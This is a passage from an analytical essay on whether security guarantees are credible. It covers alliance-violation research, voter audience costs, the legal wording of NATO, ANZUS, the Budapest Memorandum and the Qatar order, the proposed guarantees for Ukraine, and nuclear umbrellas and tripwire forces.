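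Selection can also work in the opposite direction. States in the most danger have the strongest reasons to ask for firm commitments, so firm alliances may face more attacks than loose ones. Gartzke and Gleditsch, whose work Long summarises, suspect that states write formal treaties precisely when they doubt they would help each other otherwise. Untested guarantees could therefore be more or less reliable than the measured rates. Smith's version seems most plausible for alliances backed by nuclear weapons, where misjudging the guarantor would be so disastrous, but the counts are not enough to confirm this.

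### Whether voters punish a broken promise

Researchers can also study the pressures on a leader directly. Its own voters' support is part of what a guarantor loses by breaking its word (R in the previous section's inequality). The size of this loss, called the audience cost, is hard to judge from real cases because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they may have to abandon.

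Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments in public opinion surveys. Such experiments compare people's judgments of a leader who makes a threat and backs down with their judgments of one who stays out from the start. Since the country stays out in both versions, any extra disapproval is a penalty for the empty threat. Tomz found such a penalty across a wide range of conditions, and it grew as the leader escalated further before backing down.

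Partisan loyalty does not seem to remove the penalty. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 US presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down.

Tomz did not measure the political penalty for fighting. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager objects that a leader's threat is believable only if backing down would hurt the leader more than going to war. Trager therefore measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. If a president would lose 10 points of approval by backing down and 20 by fighting an unpopular war, the president still has a political reason to back down. A foreign government that knew only about the 10-point loss could easily overestimate the president's resolve.

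Respondents may also be punishing the leader for abandoning a policy they preferred, rather than for being inconsistent. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) designed an experiment on trade agreements around this distinction. The distinction matters for security guarantees because a promise to defend a distant country may be unpopular by the time the leader has to keep it. Voters who never wanted to fight may be relieved if the leader avoids doing so.

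The penalty a leader would face for backing down can deter an adversary only if the adversary notices it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) point out in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that most experiments survey citizens of the country making the threat, although the signal has to reach the country receiving it. They asked 1,404 Americans, placed in the position of the threatened side, whether the other country's leader would be penalized for backing down. But the foreign government's view matters most, and that government may know little about another country's voters or care little about its own.

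The results are less consistent for promises of restraint. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, reasoned that voters who value consistency should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Their American respondents did disapprove more of such a president, and Quek found a similar penalty in 2017 for breaking a commitment to peace. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in 2023 and did not find that penalty for entering a conflict. A government therefore may not be able to rely on voters to enforce a negative assurance.

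### Whether other governments remember

The rest of R is mostly reputation. American officials have often argued that abandoning one ally would lead every other ally to doubt the United States. Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) tested this kind of claim against the crises between the European powers before the First World War. Mercer concluded that governments seldom judged an ally resolute for standing firm or an adversary irresolute for backing down, because they attributed such welcome behaviour to circumstances. Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the 1930s and in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. The leaders paid most attention to the opponent's power and the interests at stake, and little to whether it had carried out earlier threats.

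Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) used a different measure and reached a different answer. They analyzed disputes between states statistically and found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges.

Both findings could be true. A reputation for firmness may have most of its effect before a crisis, by deterring possible challengers from starting one. Mercer and Press studied governments that were already in a crisis, so they would have missed many of the challengers that a strong reputation had deterred. On the other hand, a state may back down because it is weak, and that weakness may also attract the next challenger. Statistical controls can reduce this confounding but are unlikely to eliminate it.

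This research is mainly about resolve in a state's own disputes, but the evidence on broken alliances is just as divided. Gibler (2008) found that leaders who violated alliances were less likely to form new ones while they remained in office. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi 2009) looked at 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had broken an alliance, 17 formed another after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not. Kimball and Alatassi suggest that other states forgive a government that lacked the military means or the domestic support to keep its word.

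Kimball and Alatassi's result does not really refute Gibler's. They follow states over decades, long enough that the leader who broke the promise has usually left office. They also record only whether a state ever found another ally, and a state with a bad record might find one but have to accept worse terms. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* reports that other states tend to bring unreliable partners into multilateral pacts, and that their allies protect themselves by signing additional alliances.

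Allies may also disagree about what counts as disloyalty. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that an ally that fears being dragged into a war more than being abandoned may welcome an American decision to leave someone else undefended. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* says that the core allies have not hedged between Washington and its rivals, even though concern about American reliability has grown sharply under Trump. They may have no better protector, in which case Washington could break a promise and lose less than the theory predicts.

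### Judging a promise with no track record

No state has ever had to punish cheating on an AI compute agreement, so there is no record of how often states do it. The alliance rates are a rough starting point and could be too high or too low. Cutting off trade is a much smaller sacrifice than fighting a war, which should make an enforcement promise easier to keep. But an invasion is usually obvious, whereas the members of an agreement might argue for months about whether a data centre had broken the rules.

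In the previous section, a challenger with little to gain held back once the chance of punishment reached 0.20. All of the overall rates in the table, including Sabrosky's, are above that. A challenger expecting a very large prize held back only at about 0.91, and all of the rates are well below that. Some untested guarantees may be that reliable, but a government could not show this from the historical record, and such a challenger would have good reason to doubt it.

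The studies may be more useful for identifying when promises fail. According to Kimball and Alatassi's review, *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that major powers and non-democracies were the most likely to violate alliances, and that major powers were prone to break promises to minor powers. Small states tend to need guarantees most and can do least to punish a great power that ignores one. Gartzke and Gleditsch dispute the finding on democracies, concluding that democracies are less reliable allies than non-democracies.

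States are also more likely to break an alliance when circumstances change after signing. The same review reports a study by Leeds and Savun of two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A shift in a member's military capabilities raised the risk that someone would end the alliance in breach of its terms by 152 per cent. A change in a member's political institutions raised it by 77 per cent, and a new alliance with an outsider by 128 per cent. In later work with Mattes and Vogel, Leeds found that the risk nearly quadrupled in non-democracies when a new leader came to power with a different base of support, but found no visible effect in democracies. An agreement about a technology that can change military power within a few years would have to survive shifts in military capabilities much more often than most alliances did.

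In the period that Kimball and Alatassi studied, members violated 66 alliances, and only 15 of the violations came during a war. In the other 51 cases, the protected state at least had a chance to find out about the violation before anyone attacked it.

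## The wording and legal force of a security promise

Some of the promises counted as broken in the alliance counts came from treaties that did not clearly oblige anyone to fight. Governments bargain hard over such wording because it determines the least a guarantor can do without breaking its promise. Loose wording lowers R, the loss from breaking a promise in the earlier inequality, because a government that stays out of a war can argue that it never promised to join.

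### What the defence treaties require

Under NATO's Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all of them, and each ally must "forthwith" help the victim. But each ally need only take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so an ally that sent ammunition and imposed sanctions could argue that it had complied. American negotiators wanted this latitude in 1949 because the Senate would not accept a treaty that took decisions about war away from Congress.

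The American treaties in Asia require less. They cover the Philippines, South Korea, Japan and, under the ANZUS treaty, Australia and New Zealand. In the ANZUS text, each party accepts that an armed attack on another in the Pacific would put its own security at risk. Each declares that it would "act to meet the common danger", but only in line with its "constitutional processes". The other treaties use very similar language. Erika de Wet, an international lawyer, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity* that this wording amounts to a duty to consult and to consider a response. De Wet thinks it has contributed to a lasting fear of abandonment among American allies in the region.

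The "constitutional processes" are mainly those of the US Congress, which has the power to declare war and to pay for it. According to Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Order Pledging to Defend Qatar's Security*, the clause acknowledges that power and does not prejudge what Congress would authorise.

The gap between NATO's Article 5 and the Asian treaties is narrower than *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) suggests. That legal memorandum, by the Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case, calls the Article 5 guarantee "automatic", but NATO members also choose their own response, and Article 11 of their treaty has them carry out its provisions in accordance with their constitutional processes. The main difference is that a NATO member has to assist the victim, while a party to one of the Asian treaties only has to act. South Korea's treaty is hardly firmer than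 the Philippines' on this point, yet few people would rate the two promises as equally credible. The difference in credibility must come mostly from outside the text, for instance from the American troops stationed in South Korea.

Some treaties fall outside this range. If Malaysia or Singapore is attacked, the Five Power Defence Arrangements of 1971 oblige Britain, Australia and New Zealand only to consult with them immediately. The Rio Treaty of 1947, which covers the Americas, is firmer, because each party undertakes to respond immediately on its own while all the parties consult about joint action. The Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case recommend the Rio Treaty as a model for a security guarantee to Ukraine. They also advise leaving out any reference to constitutional processes, because they think it could delay a response or undermine the guarantee altogether.

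How a treaty defines the territory it covers can matter as much as the verb. The treaty with Japan applies to "territories under the administration of Japan". The United States has long read this as including the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, although it takes no position on who owns them. The treaty with the Philippines covers Philippine ships and aircraft in the South China Sea, but successive American administrations have not confirmed that it covers any particular reef or island there. China could therefore occupy a disputed reef without clearly triggering the treaty, as long as it did not fire on a Philippine ship or aircraft.

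A binding treaty can also stop working without anyone formally ending it. In 1986 the United States "suspended" ANZUS with respect to New Zealand, which had refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered warships into its ports. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and according to the Lieber Institute article, Washington never gave a legal basis for suspending it.

### Security Council promises and the veto

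Non-nuclear states outside the alliances got a different kind of promise. In June 1968, shortly before the NPT opened for signature, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored UN Security Council Resolution 255. It recognised that if anyone attacked a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, or threatened to, the Council and "above all its nuclear-weapon State permanent members" would have to act immediately in accordance with the UN Charter. It also welcomed the three sponsors' stated intention to provide or support immediate assistance to any victim that had joined the NPT. Ten members voted in favour. India, which had just failed to get a guarantee of its own, abstained, as did Algeria, Brazil, France and Pakistan.

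Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such action. They are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so the states most likely to carry out a nuclear attack could block the response to it. In 1968 the one exception was Communist China, the country India feared. It had the bomb, but the government on Taiwan still held China's seat. Beijing took over the seat and its veto in 1971, which made the resolution worth even less to India.

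The Council adopted Resolution 984 unanimously in April 1995, days before NPT members met to decide whether to extend the treaty. This time all five nuclear-weapon states had made statements about their intentions. The resolution was also more specific about the help a victim might receive, such as medical, technical or humanitarian assistance and compensation from the aggressor. Permanent members could still veto Council action. Both resolutions reaffirm the right of states to defend one another without waiting for the Council, but neither obliges them to do so.

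### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with missiles and bombers to carry them. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. The shorter-range nuclear weapons had all gone to Russia by mid-1992.

Ukraine had the strategic weapons on its soil but could not fire them, because Moscow kept the launch codes. In 1993 two regiments of SS-19 missiles went into storage because parts of their warheads had passed their service life, and Ukrainian leaders concluded that they could not keep the warheads safe for long. Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles, so the country might eventually have gained full control of the weapons, but only at great expense and against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington.

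Ukraine declared in 1990 that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, partly to win international recognition. Its parliament grew more cautious as disputes with Russia over the Black Sea Fleet and other former Soviet forces continued. In November 1993 parliament ratified START I, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, but agreed to give up only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine would eliminate the weapons only in return for "reliable guarantees" that nuclear states would never use nuclear weapons or conventional forces against it, threaten it with force, violate its borders or put economic pressure on it.

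President Clinton, President Yeltsin of Russia and President Kravchuk of Ukraine settled the main terms in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and receive fuel for its nuclear power stations. In private letters they set a deadline of June 1996, which Kravchuk's government wanted to keep from voters. The United States provided over $300 million to help dismantle the weapons and doubled its other economic aid to $310 million for the year. In November 1994 the Ukrainian parliament approved membership of the NPT, but the law would take effect only after nuclear states had given guarantees in a signed "international legal instrument".

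Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the memorandum in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The three nuclear powers committed themselves to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
- refrain from the threat or use of force against its territory or independence, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter
- refrain from economic coercion aimed at subordinating Ukraine to their own interests
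- seek immediate Security Council action to assist Ukraine if it suffered aggression, or faced a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used"
- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies
- consult if questions arose about these commitments

Only the promise to go to the Security Council is a positive assurance, and it closely resembles the pledges behind Resolution 255. It is unclear whether the words "in which nuclear weapons are used" apply to both acts and threats of aggression or only to threats. If they apply to both, an invasion by tanks and infantry did not trigger even this promise. In either case, Russia could veto whatever the others proposed.

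The Americans had insisted on "assurances" to avoid implying a commitment to fight, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use the ordinary word for "guarantees." The American side therefore stated in the negotiating record that the weaker English meaning applied in every language. The Ukrainian negotiators knew about this distinction, but a Ukrainian citizen would not have learned of it from the published text.

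The signatories seldom tested the memorandum in its first two decades. In 2009 Russia and the United States jointly confirmed that the assurances still applied. In 2013, a year before Ukraine needed those assurances, Belarus, which had received an almost identical memorandum, complained that American sanctions were economic coercion. The US government replied that the sanctions were aimed at human rights violations and that the memorandum was "not legally binding".

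In February 2014 Russian forces took over airports and other key sites in Crimea, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March. Vladimir Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had signed no agreements. In 2016 Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, claimed that the Budapest Memorandum contained only one obligation, not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but the first commitment in the document is to respect Ukraine's independence and borders.

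The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent aid, but ruled out direct intervention. In March 2014 their ministers met Ukraine's in Paris for the consultations the memorandum promised, but Russia stayed away. Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea that month. In February 2022 President Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the guarantors, without success. Russia launched its full-scale invasion a few days later, and the next day it vetoed another Security Council resolution. The Western signatories then sent far more weapons and money, but they still would not fight Russia.

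### Who broke the memorandum

Russia broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force, however one interprets the other commitments. It is harder to say whether the United States and Britain also failed Ukraine.

Ukrainians who think so can point to their parliament's repeated demand for guarantees, and to the use of that word in the Ukrainian version of the memorandum. Steven Pifer, who helped negotiate the memorandum for the United States, has also written that US officials told their Ukrainian counterparts there would be a response if Russia violated it. But nothing in the document commits anyone to defend Ukraine. The parliament's own 1993 list also consists of promises not to attack or coerce Ukraine, and the memorandum contains nearly all of them. Ukraine did not get the binding legal form that its parliament had asked for.

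Washington and London never promised in the text of the memorandum to defend Ukraine, so they did not break such a promise. This makes the memorandum look worse as a security arrangement, since everything in it depended on the restraint of the state Ukraine feared most. The memorandum also seems to have had little influence on the help Ukraine eventually received. In November 2026 the Bundesregierung's *Joint Statement* (2026) reaffirmed a pledge by NATO allies to provide €70 billion in military equipment, assistance and training that year, and most of those allies had not signed the memorandum.

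Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case blame the Budapest Memorandum's failure partly on its ambiguity and lack of legal force. A legally binding memorandum might have shamed the United States into doing more in 2014. It probably would not have restrained Russia, which was already bound by the UN Charter and had also accepted Ukraine's borders in a binding 1997 friendship treaty.

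### Promises by a president alone

An American president can make a security promise faster than the Senate can approve a treaty, but may need Congress to carry out the promise. Israel discovered this over the Straits of Tiran, which connect its southern port of Eilat to the Red Sea.

Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula in 1956 and refused to leave without protection for its ships in the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to them. On 11 February 1957, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles gave the Israeli ambassador, Abba Eban, a memorandum setting out the American view that ships of every nation had a right of passage through the straits. Unless the International Court of Justice disagreed, the United States was prepared to exercise that right with American-registered ships and "to join with others to secure general recognition of this right". Congress did not vote on the memorandum.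 Israel announced that it would treat any armed interference with its ships as an attack, and withdrew in March. UN troops took up positions beside the straits, which stayed open for ten years.

In May 1967 President Nasser of Egypt had the UN troops removed and closed the straits to Israeli ships. Eban, by then foreign minister, flew to Paris, London and Washington. President de Gaulle told him that France's 1957 position no longer applied. President Johnson called the blockade illegal but wanted to try the United Nations first, then organise a joint declaration by the maritime powers and an international naval escort. He also told Eban that he could do little without Congress, where the Vietnam War had made members wary of authorising force. Very few governments offered ships. On 5 June, two weeks after Nasser announced the blockade, Israel attacked Egypt.

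Johnson did not clearly break the promise. He upheld the right of passage and was trying to join with others, which was all Dulles had offered. But Dulles had set no deadline, and Israel could not keep its reserves mobilised for long. The escort might eventually have sailed, but Israeli leaders decided that they could not wait.

In 1969 the Senate tried to limit such promises with its National Commitments Resolution, which stated that a commitment to use American forces or money for another country required action by Congress as well as the president. The resolution expressed only the Senate's opinion, and it did not stop President Trump from issuing an executive order in September 2025 that promised to protect Qatar, a small Gulf state that hosts the largest American base in the region. Israeli missiles had struck its capital, Doha, a few weeks earlier.

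Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), the United States treats any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. The United States "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary, to defend both countries' interests. Just Security puts these commitments on a par with those in American defence treaties. Earlier agreements with Bahrain and Ukraine promised only consultations.

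The order does not mention constitutional processes, which makes it sound firmer than the treaties in Asia, but Congress still has the same powers over war and spending. The closing provisions also make the order subject to the availability of funds and rule out any legally enforceable rights. An international court might still treat it as binding, because in 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to a public declaration that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific. Qatar's more immediate worry was that the next president can easily reverse an executive order, as CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* points out.

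On 28 February 2026, while Trump was still in office, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran fired missiles at Qatar the same day. On 2 March Qatar's state energy company halted production of liquefied natural gas after a drone attack on its main plant, and two days later a ballistic missile hit the American base. One strike on the gas plant cut Qatar's export capacity by nearly 17 per cent for an estimated three to five years.

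Iran's attacks on Qatar clearly met the order's trigger, and American forces were fighting Iran. But the United States was already at war with Iran for its own reasons, so the case shows little about whether it would go to war for Qatar's sake. The order failed to deter Iran, which struck Qatar along with neighbours such as the United Arab Emirates. Its drafters had written it for an attack initiated by someone other than the United States. Alliance theorists usually worry that a protected state will drag its guarantor into a war, but here Washington's own war exposed Qatar to attack. The order did not require Washington to consult Qatar before attacking Iran.

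Opinion in the region seems to have shifted, though people disagree about how far. Quilliam and Alexander (2026) argue in *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson* that Gulf states should no longer rely on American guarantees. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a researcher, Anna Jacobs, who described "diminished trust" in the United States since the war began. A Western diplomat told the newspaper that nothing significant had changed, because Gulf governments had always seen American forces as a necessary evil.

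### The guarantees proposed for Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine has tried to avoid another Budapest Memorandum. It signed military aid agreements with many partners, but their governments deliberately made them executive agreements rather than treaties. This let them take effect quickly but left them vulnerable to a loss of political will. In February 2026 Ukrainian foreign minister Andriy Sybiha said that Kyiv and the United States had almost finished drafting "guarantees, not assurances, for the first time in our history" (UNN, *Ukraine has confirmation from the US that they are ready to ratify*, 2026). Neither country had signed the draft by early December.

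The Bundesregierung text, which the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine issued in Berlin on 19 November 2026, is the fullest recent official description of the guarantees for Ukraine. They would begin once a ceasefire entered into force and "could include" continued military aid, a ceasefire monitoring system led by the United States, a European-led force in Ukraine, and a legally binding commitment to "take measures to restore peace and security" if Russia attacked again. This commitment is "subject to national procedures", so European governments have kept much the same freedom that the constitutional clauses give the United States in Asia. The text also leaves open whether the measures would have to include force.

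In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that negotiators had discussed a much more exact plan for responding to violations of the ceasefire. According to UNN's *Ukraine has agreed on a multi-level plan with Europe and the US*, a Russian violation would bring a diplomatic warning within 24 hours, along with any action the Ukrainian army needed to take to stop it. If the fighting continued, forces from a coalition of mostly European states would intervene. An expanded attack would bring a coordinated military response from Europe and the United States 72 hours after the first violation. The Express Tribune's *Ukraine agrees to multi-tiered ceasefire enforcement plan with Europe and US* (2026) noted that Reuters could not verify the account. If the account is accurate, the plan would give Ukraine deadlines for a response, which Israel lacked in 1967.

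It is less clear who would act. American negotiators have privately ruled out troops and bases in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). Early in the year, Zelensky and the leaders of France and Britain signed a declaration of intent to send a multinational force after the war, but European governments have yet to settle in law which of them would contribute, what the force's mandate would be and how it would respond to a violation. Zelensky said of the American proposal that he still had no full answer about how the guarantors would defend Ukraine and had seen nothing on paper.

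The duration of the guarantees is also unsettled. Around the end of 2025 Zelensky said the American draft offered them for 15 years and that he had asked for as many as 50. In November 2026 he was still asking for guarantees lasting "forever, or at least for decades", and certainly beyond the two years Trump had left in office.

Ratification of the American security guarantees for Ukraine has moved slowly. Around the end of 2025, a senior American official told Axios that a text based on NATO's Article 5 would go to the Senate within days, according to Censor.net's *US preparing Ukraine security guarantees for Senate ratification*. Eleven months later, the United States wanted to put the guarantees in a final peace deal instead. Jared Kushner, an American envoy, wrote on 22 November that Trump would agree only if the wider arrangements "made it very unlikely that the guarantee would be used",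 as quoted in Fakti.bg's *Kushner Proposes Guarantees for Ukraine, but No Automatic Protection*. Kushner added that American constitutional and legislative procedures would apply.

Every guarantor hopes never to have to act, so Kushner's condition is not unreasonable in itself. But stating it in public is unwise, because it suggests to Moscow that the United States might not sign if it thought it would have to fight.

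Russia's views also limit what the guarantors can offer. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said on 9 November that any guarantees would have to be acceptable to Moscow. Daily Sabah's *US says Russia open to NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten days later Kushner said Russia appeared willing to accept NATO-style guarantees. In public, Russian officials have rejected such guarantees and called foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target". Requiring Moscow's consent brings back the problem of the Security Council veto, because the likely attacker helps decide how strong the protection is. Russia might accept a strong guarantee because it had no plans to attack again or because it did not expect anyone to honour the guarantee, and its consent alone would not show which reason applied.

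American, European and Ukrainian officials reviewed the guarantees again on 4 December. The statement that followed called them "essential to a comprehensive settlement", as quoted in UNN's *Europe, NATO and Ukraine following consultations with the US called on Russia* (2026). The first published version listed the United States as a signatory, but a later version did not, according to The Insider's *Евросоюз, страны Е5, НАТО и Украина опубликовали совместное заявление*. The parties had set no date for talks with Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*.

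### A checklist for reading a security promise

A government that is offered a security promise, or a promise to punish cheating, can ask five questions about the text:

1. Trigger: what event brings the promise into force, and could the attacker stay just below that level?
2. Required action: what is the least the guarantor could do and still claim to have complied?
3. Decision-maker: who decides that the trigger has occurred and chooses the response, and can the attacker or one of its friends block the decision?
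4. Time limit: how soon must the guarantor act, and when does the promise expire?
5. Ratification: has the legislature that controls war and money approved the promise, and can a new leader cancel it alone?

| Promise | Trigger | Required action | Decision-maker | Time limit | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, Article 5 | Armed attack on a member in Europe or North America | Assist the victim by means each ally chooses | Each ally | "Forthwith"; no expiry, but members can leave | Yes |
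| US treaties in Asia | Armed attack in the area the treaty covers | "Act to meet the common danger" | Each government, under its constitution | No deadline; no expiry, but parties can leave | Yes |
| Resolution 984 (1995) | Nuclear attack or threat against a non-nuclear NPT member | Seek help through the Security Council | The Council, subject to veto | "Immediately"; no expiry | None |
| Budapest Memorandum, promise of help (1994) | Aggression, perhaps only if it involves nuclear weapons | Seek Security Council action | The Council, subject to veto | "Immediate"; no expiry | None by the US Senate |
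| Tiran memorandum (1957) | None stated | Use the straits and join others in upholding the right of passage | US president | None | None |
| Qatar order (2025) | Armed attack on territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | "All lawful and appropriate measures" | US president | No deadline; lasts until a president revokes it | None |
| Ukraine proposal (November 2026) | New Russian armed attack | "Measures to restore peace and security" | Unsettled | Unsettled | Promised, not begun |

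## Troops abroad and the nuclear umbrella

Extended deterrence is the threat to respond to an attack on an ally. Guarantors make this threat believable mainly by stationing forces abroad, as the United States does in South Korea. The nuclear umbrella, a promise to use nuclear weapons in an ally's defence if necessary, is the hardest version to believe because carrying it out could lead to the destruction of the guarantor's own cities.

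### New York for Paris

In *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, Sukin describes the ally's question as whether the United States would really "risk New York for Paris". People usually credit the question to Charles de Gaulle, the French president. The released parts of the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), the State Department's record of his talk with President Kennedy in Paris, contain the argument but not the phrase.

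De Gaulle said that the United States had a practical monopoly on nuclear weapons when NATO began. By 1961 each superpower could destroy the other, and he expected Washington to use its nuclear weapons only if it felt its own territory was directly threatened. In the earlier inequality, C had risen to include the loss of American cities, while V and R had stayed roughly the same.

Kennedy replied that defending Europe and defending the United States were the same thing, because an enemy that took over Europe's resources and manpower would certainly defeat America. He was claiming, in effect, that V was as large for France as for California. De Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," and then asked whether anyone could be certain. He wanted to know when the weapons would be used, and thought that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

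Kennedy reasonably replied by asking why West Germany should trust a French guarantee if France could not trust an American one. De Gaulle said that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic. He had a point, since a Soviet army in West Germany would be on France's border. But he had already conceded that France, too, would use nuclear weapons only if it felt directly threatened.

De Gaulle had first tried to get a say in American decisions. In September 1958 he proposed a three-power organisation with the United States and Britain, according to *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967). In 1960 he complained again about the lack of consultation and asked for a meeting of the three heads of government. *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Kohler)* records only meetings of ministers and officials. France tested its first nuclear weapon in February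 1960. In 1966 it left NATO's integrated military command but stayed in the alliance.

A more believable guarantee might not have stopped the French programme, which began before de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. He also told Kennedy that the French would not obey a government that was not responsible for their defence, and he linked a recent revolt by French generals to the loss of that responsibility. Even a sincere American promise could not have addressed that concern.

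Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the later 1960s, thought that American retaliation needed to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Russians but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. Both figures can be right. In the earlier formula for the challenger's threshold, 5 per cent is enough if the challenger would lose 19 times as much from punishment as it could gain, which is plausible for a nuclear war. The ally does a different sum. If it expects harm H from being abandoned and could build its own weapons at cost K, it will rely on the guarantor only while

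(1 − p)H ≤ K.

If H is twenty times K, p must be at least 0.95. An ally may therefore start building a bomb while the umbrella is still deterring its enemy, partly because it cannot know what its enemy believes.

### What forces on the spot change

Kennedy told de Gaulle that American troops were in Europe partly so that an attack on the allies would be "physically and automatically an attack on the United States". Stationing troops in an ally's country raises R because a guarantor whose soldiers are already under fire has to decide whether to pull them out, rather than whether to enter the war. If some have died, leaving may be harder to defend at home.

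A token force affects only R, but a larger one can also raise V and lower C. In the earlier example V was 30 and C was 100, so R had to be at least 70. Suppose that V came from an even chance of saving something worth 60. Troops that can slow the invader might raise that chance to 80 per cent, which lifts V to 48. If they also reduce the expected losses from the war, C, to 70, because holding ground is easier than retaking it, R needs to be only 22.

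Shared planning helps reinforcements arrive before the attacker has won. It also gives the guarantor some control over its ally. Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that joint planning between the two armies reduces the risk that the ally will drag its guarantor into a war. Narang finds that non-nuclear states with more precise and institutionalised nuclear alliances spend less on defence and are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Governments that already trust each other may find such arrangements easier to agree on, so existing trust may explain some of these effects.

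Nuclear sharing does less to change the guarantor's choice. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe that allied or American aircraft could deliver. A president may feel pressure to use weapons near the front before the enemy destroys them, and the allies have a part in planning and delivery. But an American president still has to authorize their use, and the Soviet Union, or now Russia, could still destroy American cities in reply. Kennedy told de Gaulle he was considering putting some weapons under NATO control, and immediately asked who would give the order to fire them.

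Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) find in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* that allying with a nuclear-armed state does more to prevent armed conflict than hosting its nuclear weapons. Lanoszka likewise thinks allies judge a guarantee more by the troops than by the tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons.

Stronger conventional forces can worry an ally too. Kennedy wanted them so that a local clash, such as one over Berlin, would not lead straight to nuclear war. De Gaulle took this to mean that Washington would wait longer before using nuclear weapons. He said that if Washington used only tactical ones, they would devastate western and central Europe while leaving Russia and the United States unharmed.

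### Whether a tripwire force would bring in the rest

Schelling made the best-known case for a small force, using the garrison in West Berlin as his example. About 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have held the city against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and in a manner that "guarantees that the action cannot stop there". Such a contingent, called a tripwire force, is too small to affect the local balance of power. Its value lies in the response that its soldiers' deaths would supposedly compel.

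In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) doubt that the deaths would compel a government to fight. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing peacekeepers there in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losses in 1993. Neither withdrawal caused a public backlash. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. None of these cases involved the invasion of a treaty ally, where far more would have been at stake, but they show that a government can respond to such losses by withdrawing or by not retaliating.

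An attacker that expects the guarantor to respond may still attack if it can win before help arrives. It can then dig in, leaving the guarantor to either accept the result or fight a longer, harder war. Reiter and Poast find this reasoning in Soviet records on Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, compared with a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, a presence that American officials called a "trip-wire".

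Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea in April 1950, after Kim Il Sung promised victory within days. He told Kim that the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses". The United States kept its promise to act when the North attacked in June, but that promise had not deterred the attack.

The comparison is suggestive, but troop numbers were not all that changed between the two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won the civil war in China that autumn. Reiter and Poast show that Stalin kept worrying about American intervention and wanted to win before it could happen. They do not claim that the withdrawal was enough by itself to cause the invasion.

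They also challenge Schelling's favourite case, the Berlin garrison. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin in 1948, the 1950s or the early 1960s, so the garrison may have had no attack to deter. This weakens the case but doesn't settle it, because a government that is sure an attack would mean war with the United States has little reason to plan one.

Musgrave and Ward have tested the effect on American public opinion. In an early experiment, which they describe in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a* (2018), 1,200 people recruited online each read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios and measured how each affected support for American intervention.

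| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Approximate change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
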